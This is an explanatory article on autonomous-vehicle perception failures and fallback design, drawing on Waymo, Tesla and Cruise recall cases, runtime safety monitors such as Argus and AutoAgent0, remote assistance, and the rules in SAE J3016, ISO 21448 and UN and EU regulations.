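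Waymo restricted its vehicles the same day and decided on a recall four days later. The recall covered 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. On faster roads, the software "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) warns that this can cause a loss of control.

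The vehicle detected the water well enough to slow down. The planner still had to decide whether the water was too deep, and a camera or lidar may not be able to measure depth from the surface. The recall report gives no cause, so the software may have underestimated the depth or given too little weight to the danger of entering the water. The defect occurred on faster roads, where stopping in a lane is more dangerous, so the planner may also have given too much weight to the risk of a rear-end collision.

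Slowing down reduces the harm from hitting debris much more than the harm from entering deep water. In the earlier threshold example, slowing cut the penalty for a real hazard from 1,000 to 200, which made it the best choice up to a probability of 9.5%. If slowing cuts the penalty only to 900, it is the best choice only between 1% and 2.1%, and above that the vehicle should stop. A planner that treats a flood like debris will therefore keep going when it should stop.

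Vehicles can also make the opposite mistake. Traffic Technology Today describes a Waymo vehicle that stalled at water on a road in Austin in early May, while witnesses saw human drivers pass through the next lane without difficulty.

Waymo's temporary remedy was to keep vehicles away from floods so that they would not have to make the decision. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps to exclude faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. According to NHTSA's letter of May 11, the final remedy was still under development, and Waymo must submit an amended report once it has that remedy.

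Such restrictions depend on predicting where and when a road will flood. Later in May, floodwater stranded several Waymo vehicles in Atlanta, including one carrying a journalist, according to RecentlyHeard's *Atlanta Waymos Stuck In Road Flooding Prompt Pause In Operations*, a repost of a local newspaper report. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its Bay Area service on November 18 because of heavy rain and flooding. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, adds that several robotaxis had caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets. These jams are much less dangerous than a car being swept into a creek, but they can still block an ambulance.

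### Gates, chains and poles

An earlier recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covered 1,212 Waymo vehicles whose software could let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had opened an investigation in May 2024 and cited seven such collisions since December 2022. Waymo then told the agency about nine more, the last in December 2024. None of the 16 collisions injured anyone.

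The recall report attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barrier or how it responded, without specifying which. A chain could cause either problem. In the earlier lidar example, neighbouring beams were about 5 centimetres apart in height at 20 metres, so much of a chain one centimetre thick could hang between them. If only a few points on the chain returned a signal, the software might draw several small boxes, and the planner might route the vehicle through a gap between them. The planner needs the boxes grouped into one barrier across the whole path, even if the software can't identify the barrier as a chain.

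Waymo began releasing improved software on November 7, 2024, and had installed it in every vehicle by December 26. The company says the update significantly reduced the likelihood of these collisions. It formally recalled the old software in May 2025, months after replacing it. Waymo had also issued a recall in 2024 after one of its vehicles hit a utility pole in Phoenix.

Other recalls also concern the software's priorities, as the construction-zone recall partly did. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes Waymo's remedy in its recall over school buses, which stops the software from giving undue priority to keeping out of other vehicles' way. A better detector would not have fixed this problem. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour between late September and mid-November 2025, and no collisions.

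### Braking for nothing

A planner that treats every uncertain detection as a hazard will brake for shadows. NHTSA investigated this problem, often called phantom braking, in an estimated 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. It opened the investigation in February 2022 after 314 complaints and closed it on June 29, 2026, without requiring any action from Tesla.

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts 25,900 reported incidents, including complaints to Tesla. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing in the lane ahead. Those figures imply a deceleration between 1.5 and 9 m/s². Many incidents happened in sunshine with shadows on the road. Some of Tesla's data also coincided with its move away from radar in mid-2021.

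NHTSA found no crashes or injuries. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely. Tesla released two updates in early 2022 to address the problem, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency closed the case because of this decline and the low demonstrated hazard, but states that closing it is not a finding that no defect exists. The number of complaints is an imperfect measure of the problem, because NHTSA found that complaints rose around recalls and news coverage.

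The limited loss of speed helps explain why these incidents caused no crashes. If the driver behind brakes equally hard but reacts $r$ seconds later, the gap between the cars shrinks by $r$ times the speed lost. At 30 m/s, a driver following 1.5 seconds behind is 45 metres back. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, a sudden loss of 20 mph shortens the gap by about 13 metres, while a complete stop closes it entirely.

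Needless braking is therefore much more dangerous if it continues to a full stop. Tesla's drivers could end the braking by pressing the accelerator, but a driverless robotaxi has to detect for itself that the road is clear. If its software can't identify the shadow, the cautious assumptions that made the car brake may also keep it from moving again.

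## Fallback: deterministic backup, remote help and stopping

A driverless car can't wait in its lane indefinitely after braking for something it can't identify. If the alarm persists, the system has to switch from normal driving to a fallback. The fallback usually aims for the minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The name is misleading because the risk in this state need not be minimal, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. For example, a car standing in the middle lane of a motorway can be in its minimal risk condition.

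### Responses to a lasting alarm

Stopping is only one of the possible responses, and each has its own requirements:

| Response | Typical trigger | What it still needs from perception | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the speed | A doubtful alarm or falling visibility | The lane and the traffic behind | Traffic follows closely, or the hazard is one that low speed doesn't make safe, such as deep water |
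| Switch to simpler perception | Networks disagree, or the scene is unlike their training data | At least one sensor with a usable signal | The same cause, such as smoke, affects the backup too |
| Ask a remote human | A question that a person could answer from the camera images | Clear images, and obstacle detection while carrying out the answer | The vehicle has only seconds to act, or has no connection |
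| Pull over | The trip can't continue, but the vehicle can still steer and locate itself | A clear path to the roadside and clear space around and under the vehicle | After a collision, or when a cyclist may be passing unseen |
| Stop in lane | The vehicle has no path it can trust | The distance to traffic behind | On a fast road, on a railway crossing or in the way of an ambulance |

A sensible rule is to choose the response that disrupts the trip least, provided the vehicle can still detect what it needs to carry out that response safely. Suppose mud covers a robotaxi's right-hand camera. The map shows a free lay-by on the right, but the vehicle can't confirm that no cyclist is approaching on that side. It should stop in its lane or ask for help, even though the lay-by would be a better place to stop.

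Slowing down while keeping to the lane is one of the less demanding fallbacks. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested it in a motorway simulator with faulty route commands, such as one that skipped a required checkpoint. Their monitor rejected commands that it predicted would fail and used the fallback instead, which raised the share of completed missions from 44% to 73%. They injected no faults into perception, so the test doesn't show what happens when the vehicle has also misjudged where the lane is.

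Before pulling over, the vehicle has to find a place to stop. FORTRESS, a system that looks for stopping places before an alarm, can shorten that search, but the vehicle still has to confirm that the way there is clear.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

Perception Simplex uses a geometric lidar check only to brake. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that would let the vehicle keep driving on geometric perception, at least under restrictions.

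In normal operation, several different neural networks each produce a list of objects. A function monitor compares the lists within a safety zone, as in the team's 2024 test on a model car. If one network's list differs from the others, a voter excludes it and combines the rest.

Voting works well against independent errors. If three networks each independently miss an obstacle 5% of the time, at least two miss it only 0.7% of the time. Voting can make the result worse when most of the networks share an error. The design requires a majority to confirm each object, so if one network detects the ladder and two do not, the voter excludes the network that was right.

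An anomaly monitor covers some of these cases by using an autoencoder or a similar network to check whether the camera image resembles the training data. If the image doesn't, the system switches from the neural networks to rule-based software that fits simple shapes to clusters of lidar points. This software classifies rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians, but a ladder lying flat fits neither shape. After the switch, the vehicle can continue with restrictions or come to a controlled stop.

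The researchers installed the two monitors in a Volkswagen ID.3 and staged two scenes in a car park. In one, they fixed a poster of a car to a box in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified it as a truck, while the lidar network did not classify it as a vehicle. With only two networks, the monitor couldn't use a majority vote to determine which was wrong, so it triggered an emergency stop when the box entered the zone.

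In the other scene, a person lay on the ground in the car's path. The anomaly monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and triggered an emergency stop, and the system recorded the scene. After the researchers retrained the network on that recording, it recognised the person, and the monitor raised no alarm. This is weak evidence of learning, because the second run repeated the scene the network had just trained on. Without an alarm, the car's ordinary planner would also need to stop for the person, and the paper doesn't report whether it did.

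Aslam and colleagues describe the evaluation as qualitative and give no rates of missed hazards or false alarms. They tested each monitor separately and have not yet tested the switch to geometric perception. The tests therefore show that the monitors can stop a car in two prepared scenes, but not that the car can drive safely on its backup.

### Argus and the planned path

Argus, the monitor mentioned earlier, checks an end-to-end planner's path for collisions and ignored stop signals over the next three seconds, and also checks for stalling. To allow for errors, it gradually enlarges the predicted outline of its own vehicle to 130% of its real size and those of other vehicles to 200% (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *ARGUS*).

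Argus counts recent warnings before it intervenes. In the best setting, the threshold for a likely collision is four warnings in the last five checks. Argus then takes control, searches a grid for a way around fixed obstacles, and sets the speed with a model of how drivers keep their distance. It returns control only after 20 checks in a row without a warning.

The researchers tested Argus with three end-to-end planners, VAD, UniAD and TCP, on 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. The planners completed 14–17% of the routes without a violation on their own and 33–40% with Argus. Collisions fell by about half, from 8–11 to 4–5 per kilometre. No planner completed any of 20 longer routes, with or without Argus.

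Wang and colleagues also report that Argus raised the driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for violations, by an average of 150%. That figure is the mean of a 54% gain on the short routes and a 247% gain on the long ones, where the scores were close to zero. On the long routes, UniAD's score rose from 0.5 to 2.1 out of 100, so it still failed almost completely.

Argus has a formal guarantee that the vehicle stays safe or returns to safety in the next frame. The guarantee covers only the three hazards above and assumes accurate perception and an accurate model of how things move. In another test, the researchers gave Argus the simulator's own data on surrounding objects, and the vehicle still had about four collisions per kilometre. Other road users may have caused some of these, but better perception alone is evidently not enough to make the guarantee hold.

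The speed model also relies on unrealistic brakes. It aims for a gap to the object ahead of

$$s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

where $v$ is the vehicle's speed and $\Delta v$ is how fast it is closing in. Argus sets the minimum gap $s_0$ to 4 metres, the time allowance $T$ to 0.25 seconds, the maximum acceleration $a$ to 11 m/s² and the comfortable braking $b$ to 20 m/s². No ordinary car can brake that hard. For a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s, the formula gives a gap of about 15 metres, less than the 16 metres it would need to stop at 7 m/s². With an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 6 m/s², the gap would be 40 metres. A real car would have to react earlier than the simulated one, which would probably cause more needless takeovers.

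### AutoAgent0 and recovery manoeuvres

Argus always uses the same method to work out a new path. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a monitor that can try several manoeuvres and check each one before the vehicle carries it out. It begins by correcting the list of nearby objects, partly by comparing the cameras with the lidar. It then scores every path that the driving model proposes:

$$\text{score} = N \cdot D \cdot P \cdot \frac{5T + 5E + 2L}{12}$$

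$N$ is 0 if the path leads to a collision and 1 otherwise. $D$ is 1 if the path ends in a driving or parking lane, 0.5 on the shoulder and 0 off the road. $T$ is 1 if the vehicle would always have enough time before any collision. $E$ measures progress on a scale from 0 to 1, and $L$ is 1 if the path ends within 1.5 metres of the centre of a lane. $P$ is 0 if $T$ is 0 because of a pedestrian. A path normally needs a score of at least 0.43.

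Under this formula, a path that leaves too little time to a collision with a fixed obstacle, such as a ladder, can still pass. Its $T$ is 0, but it can score 7/12, or 0.58, and pass if it doesn't also fail the collision check. The extra veto applies only to pedestrians. A path that ends on the shoulder will normally be more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane, so it can score at most 0.5 × 10/12, or 0.42. The monitor would therefore reject pulling over onto even a safe motorway shoulder.

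If no proposed path passes, a vision-language model chooses from 15 recovery manoeuvres, such as reversing or borrowing the next lane. Software generates versions of the chosen manoeuvre with different speeds and distances, and checks each with the same formula. If they all fail, the model receives the reasons and can choose again, up to a limit. If nothing passes, the vehicle brakes. This braking has not passed the check either, so its safety is not assured. It might cause a rear-end collision or leave the vehicle in the path of crossing traffic.

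The researchers tested AutoAgent0 on unusual scenes in CARLA, adding its parts one at a time to a driving model called SparseDriveV2:

| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With path checks | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With corrected object list as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

Rejecting dangerous paths prevented most collisions but left more vehicles stuck. The recovery manoeuvres got many of them moving again, but nearly tripled the number of collisions compared with braking alone. Whether the manoeuvres are an improvement depends on how many completed trips are worth one extra collision. Braking alone might be the better choice for a vehicle carrying passengers past pedestrians.

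The gains varied with the driving model. AutoAgent0 raised UniAD's success rate from 32% to 69%, but raised the stronger BridgeDrive's only from 85% to 90%. SparseDriveV2 also reached 90% when given perfect information about the scene, so perception errors caused many of its remaining failures.

None of these tests required a decision in real time. The simulator paused while the vision-language model ran, and in a separate test Claude Opus 5 took a median of 4.7 seconds per request. A car at 30 mph travels 63 metres in that time. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't demonstrated protection during such a delay, and that a real vehicle would need independent low-level safety control while it waits.

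### Remote assistance

A human can often resolve a scene that defeats the software, such as a police officer waving traffic across a solid line. Companies organise this differently, but a typical request goes through these steps:

1. The vehicle slows or stops because it can't choose a safe path.
2. It sends camera images and a question, such as whether it may pass the obstacle on the left.
3. A remote worker connects, studies the scene and selects an answer or draws a suggested path.
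4. The vehicle checks the suggestion against its own detections.
5. It carries out the suggestion, or rejects it and asks again.

J3016 calls this remote assistance and distinguishes it from remote driving, in which a human steers and brakes from a distance. In remote assistance the vehicle's software stays in control, so a bad connection delays the answer but doesn't leave the vehicle without a driver. Zoox described the help its vehicle received in the Las Vegas smoke as guidance of this kind. The Connected Dependability Cage allows for both. Its control centre can change the vehicle's driving mode, order an emergency stop or drive the vehicle remotely, and the operator then takes responsibility for safety until the problem is resolved.

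Delay limits what a remote worker can do. Suppose the worker takes 2 seconds to connect, 8 to understand the scene and 1 to reply. A car at 25 mph travels about 120 metres in those 11 seconds, so it can't rely on an answer to avoid a ladder 50 metres ahead. It has to make itself safe before requesting help. Remote driving removes the wait for an answer once the operator is connected, but adds the network delay to every action. With 0.3 seconds of delay and 1.5 seconds for the operator to react, a car at the same speed travels 20 metres before its brakes respond.

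Remote assistance adds human judgement but still depends on the vehicle's perception, because the vehicle checks suggestions against what it has detected. If it has missed an obstacle, its check won't reject a suggested path that passes through that obstacle. If it has detected something that isn't there, it may reject a correct answer.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut disabled traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Waymo's vehicles are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo said afterwards that its vehicles had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many vehicles sent requests at once that the answers were delayed, and the waiting vehicles added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

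Each request was reasonable by itself, since a single car that waits half a minute at a dark junction causes little trouble and may avoid a crash. But the same event triggered requests across the whole fleet, and staffing for remote assistance normally relies on vehicles needing help at different times.

A calculation with assumed numbers, not Waymo's figures, shows how suddenly such a system can fail. A fleet of 600 cars has 10 remote workers, who each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car sends a request once every two hours. That makes 5 requests a minute, which keeps the workers busy a quarter of the time.

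During a power cut, suppose each moving car reaches a dark signal every three minutes and asks for confirmation at one in five. That is one request per car every 15 minutes, or 40 a minute for the whole fleet, twice what the staff can handle. Waiting cars make no new requests, so if $W$ cars are waiting, the queue stops growing when

$$\frac{600 - W}{15} = 20$$

This gives $W = 300$. Half the fleet is stopped at junctions, and each car waits 15 minutes for a task that takes a worker 30 seconds. The queue grows to nearly 150 cars in ten minutes.

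The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that waiting cars don't block moving ones. It may also overstate response times, since workers who have already confirmed one dark signal could answer the next request faster.

Doubling the staff would only just match the initial rate of requests, and a company can't keep that many people on duty for a rare event. Answering the question once for every car would be more effective. Waymo said it would give its vehicles information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces requests but also removes some human checks, so the vehicles have to be good at judging who goes first at a four-way stop. A company could also limit how many vehicles enter an affected area, or have waiting cars pull over before the junction.

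### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. A human-driven Nissan had hit her first and knocked her into the car's path. Koopman reconstructed the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent:

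| Seconds from the car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian cross, but the software doesn't consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −2.0 | The software loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering |
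| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect |
| 5.8 | Spinning wheels trigger a degraded mode |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car had stopped reliably classifying the pedestrian as one, but it still braked because it detected occupied space ahead and treated it as a possible vulnerable person. It braked too late to avoid hitting her. According to the Exponent report, braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented the collision.

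According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the car "braked aggressively", but Koopman's timeline shows that it slowed by only half a mile per hour before the impact and that its deceleration exceeded 0.5 g only afterwards.

The fallback then made the injuries worse. Cruise's software chose its response based on the type of collision, including the location and apparent severity of the impact. In many cases the car would pull over, and in others it would stay where it was. The software classified this collision as a side impact, so it ordered the car to pull over with the pedestrian underneath. According to the recall report, the error came from the collision detection subsystem and could occur when a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of the car.

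The pedestrian was so close that the car's body hid her from much of the lidar, and the software had no reliable track of her just before the impact. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move.

Remote staff could not prevent the manoeuvre, because the car moved again a twentieth of a second after stopping. When they connected, they saw that it was "already pulling over to the side". Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed their permission to move, because the software had recently tracked a pedestrian who had probably been hit and then disappeared.

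The car eventually stopped because its software reacted to a loss of traction. The trapped pedestrian was resisting the car's motion, which made the left front wheel spin, but the software didn't recognise the cause. The car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Wheel speed was useful here because it didn't depend on the cameras, lidar or object tracking that had led the software to misinterpret the collision.

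Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the pedestrian. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because, according to the agency, the company had not disclosed that the car had dragged the pedestrian when they met the morning after the crash. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 affected driving systems on November 7. It said the updated software would have kept the car stationary.

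The commissioned reports contain admissions damaging to Cruise, which makes their account of the car's errors more credible, but they are not fully independent. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that the firm's report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions. Both reports also excluded safety engineering practices from their scope.

### When a stopped vehicle should stay put

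A fallback often starts because perception has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the same perception being right. Cruise's pull-over required correct information about what the car had hit, where that object was and whether the path to the kerb was clear, all of which the collision had just made harder to determine.

Moving again therefore requires stronger evidence than staying still. Suppose pulling over lowers the chance of a rear-end collision from 0.5% to 0.1%. If the penalty is 100 for that collision and 10,000 for dragging a person, pulling over reduces the expected penalty from rear-end collisions by 0.4, but it becomes the worse choice if the chance that somebody is under the car exceeds 0.004%, or one in 25,000. These penalties are invented, but no plausible values would justify moving after hitting something that the software had classified as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds earlier.

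After any frontal contact, or after a nearby person disappears from tracking, a safer design would keep the car stationary until independent evidence shows it is safe to move. A remote worker could check cameras aimed around and beneath the car, or ask a passenger or bystander to look. As soon as the car starts to move, the software could also compare the motors' effort with the car's movement, and stop the car immediately if something resists.

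Staying put also has risks. A car on a railway crossing may have to move even if its perception is doubtful, and a stationary car on a dark motorway may cause a second crash. Designers can assign a response to each place in advance, and the car can then select one using the map and its last reliable position. On a 25 mph city street, where the Cruise crash happened, waiting would have done very little harm.

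### Standards and rules

The 2021 edition of J3016 assigns responsibility for the fallback by level of automation. At Level 3, a human in the vehicle must be ready to take over. At Levels 4 and 5, which include driverless taxis, the system itself must be able to reach a minimal risk condition. The standard classifies driving systems but doesn't set safety requirements, so a system can meet the definition of Level 4 and still stop in a dangerous place.

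ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but isn't capable enough for the situation. The Cruise crash fits this description, since Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The standard requires developers to look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the risk and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A fallback is one way to reduce the risk, but the standard doesn't prescribe when a vehicle should pull over or stay where it is.

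United Nations Regulation No. 157 is more specific, but it covers only automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads with a driver in the seat. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the system must begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It switches on the hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s². Stopping at that rate from the regulation's top speed of 130 km/h takes at least 163 metres, so a system that can't interpret the road ahead must still follow it for some distance.

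The UN has also drafted a broader regulation that covers vehicles without a driver and requires manufacturers to present a structured safety case. The UN scheduled the vote on it for June 2026. Regulation No. 157 took about seven months from adoption to entry into force, so on the same timetable the new rules would apply in January 2027 at the earliest. The United States doesn't apply UN vehicle regulations, so neither regulation governs robotaxis in San Francisco.

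In the European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 sets the technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. The vehicle must stop in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road, and must aim to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s² except in a severe failure. It may leave this minimal risk condition only after a check confirms that the cause is gone. Either a human operator or the driving system itself can make this check. If the system relied on the same perception that had misread the scene, a car in the position of Cruise's could pass the check and drive on.
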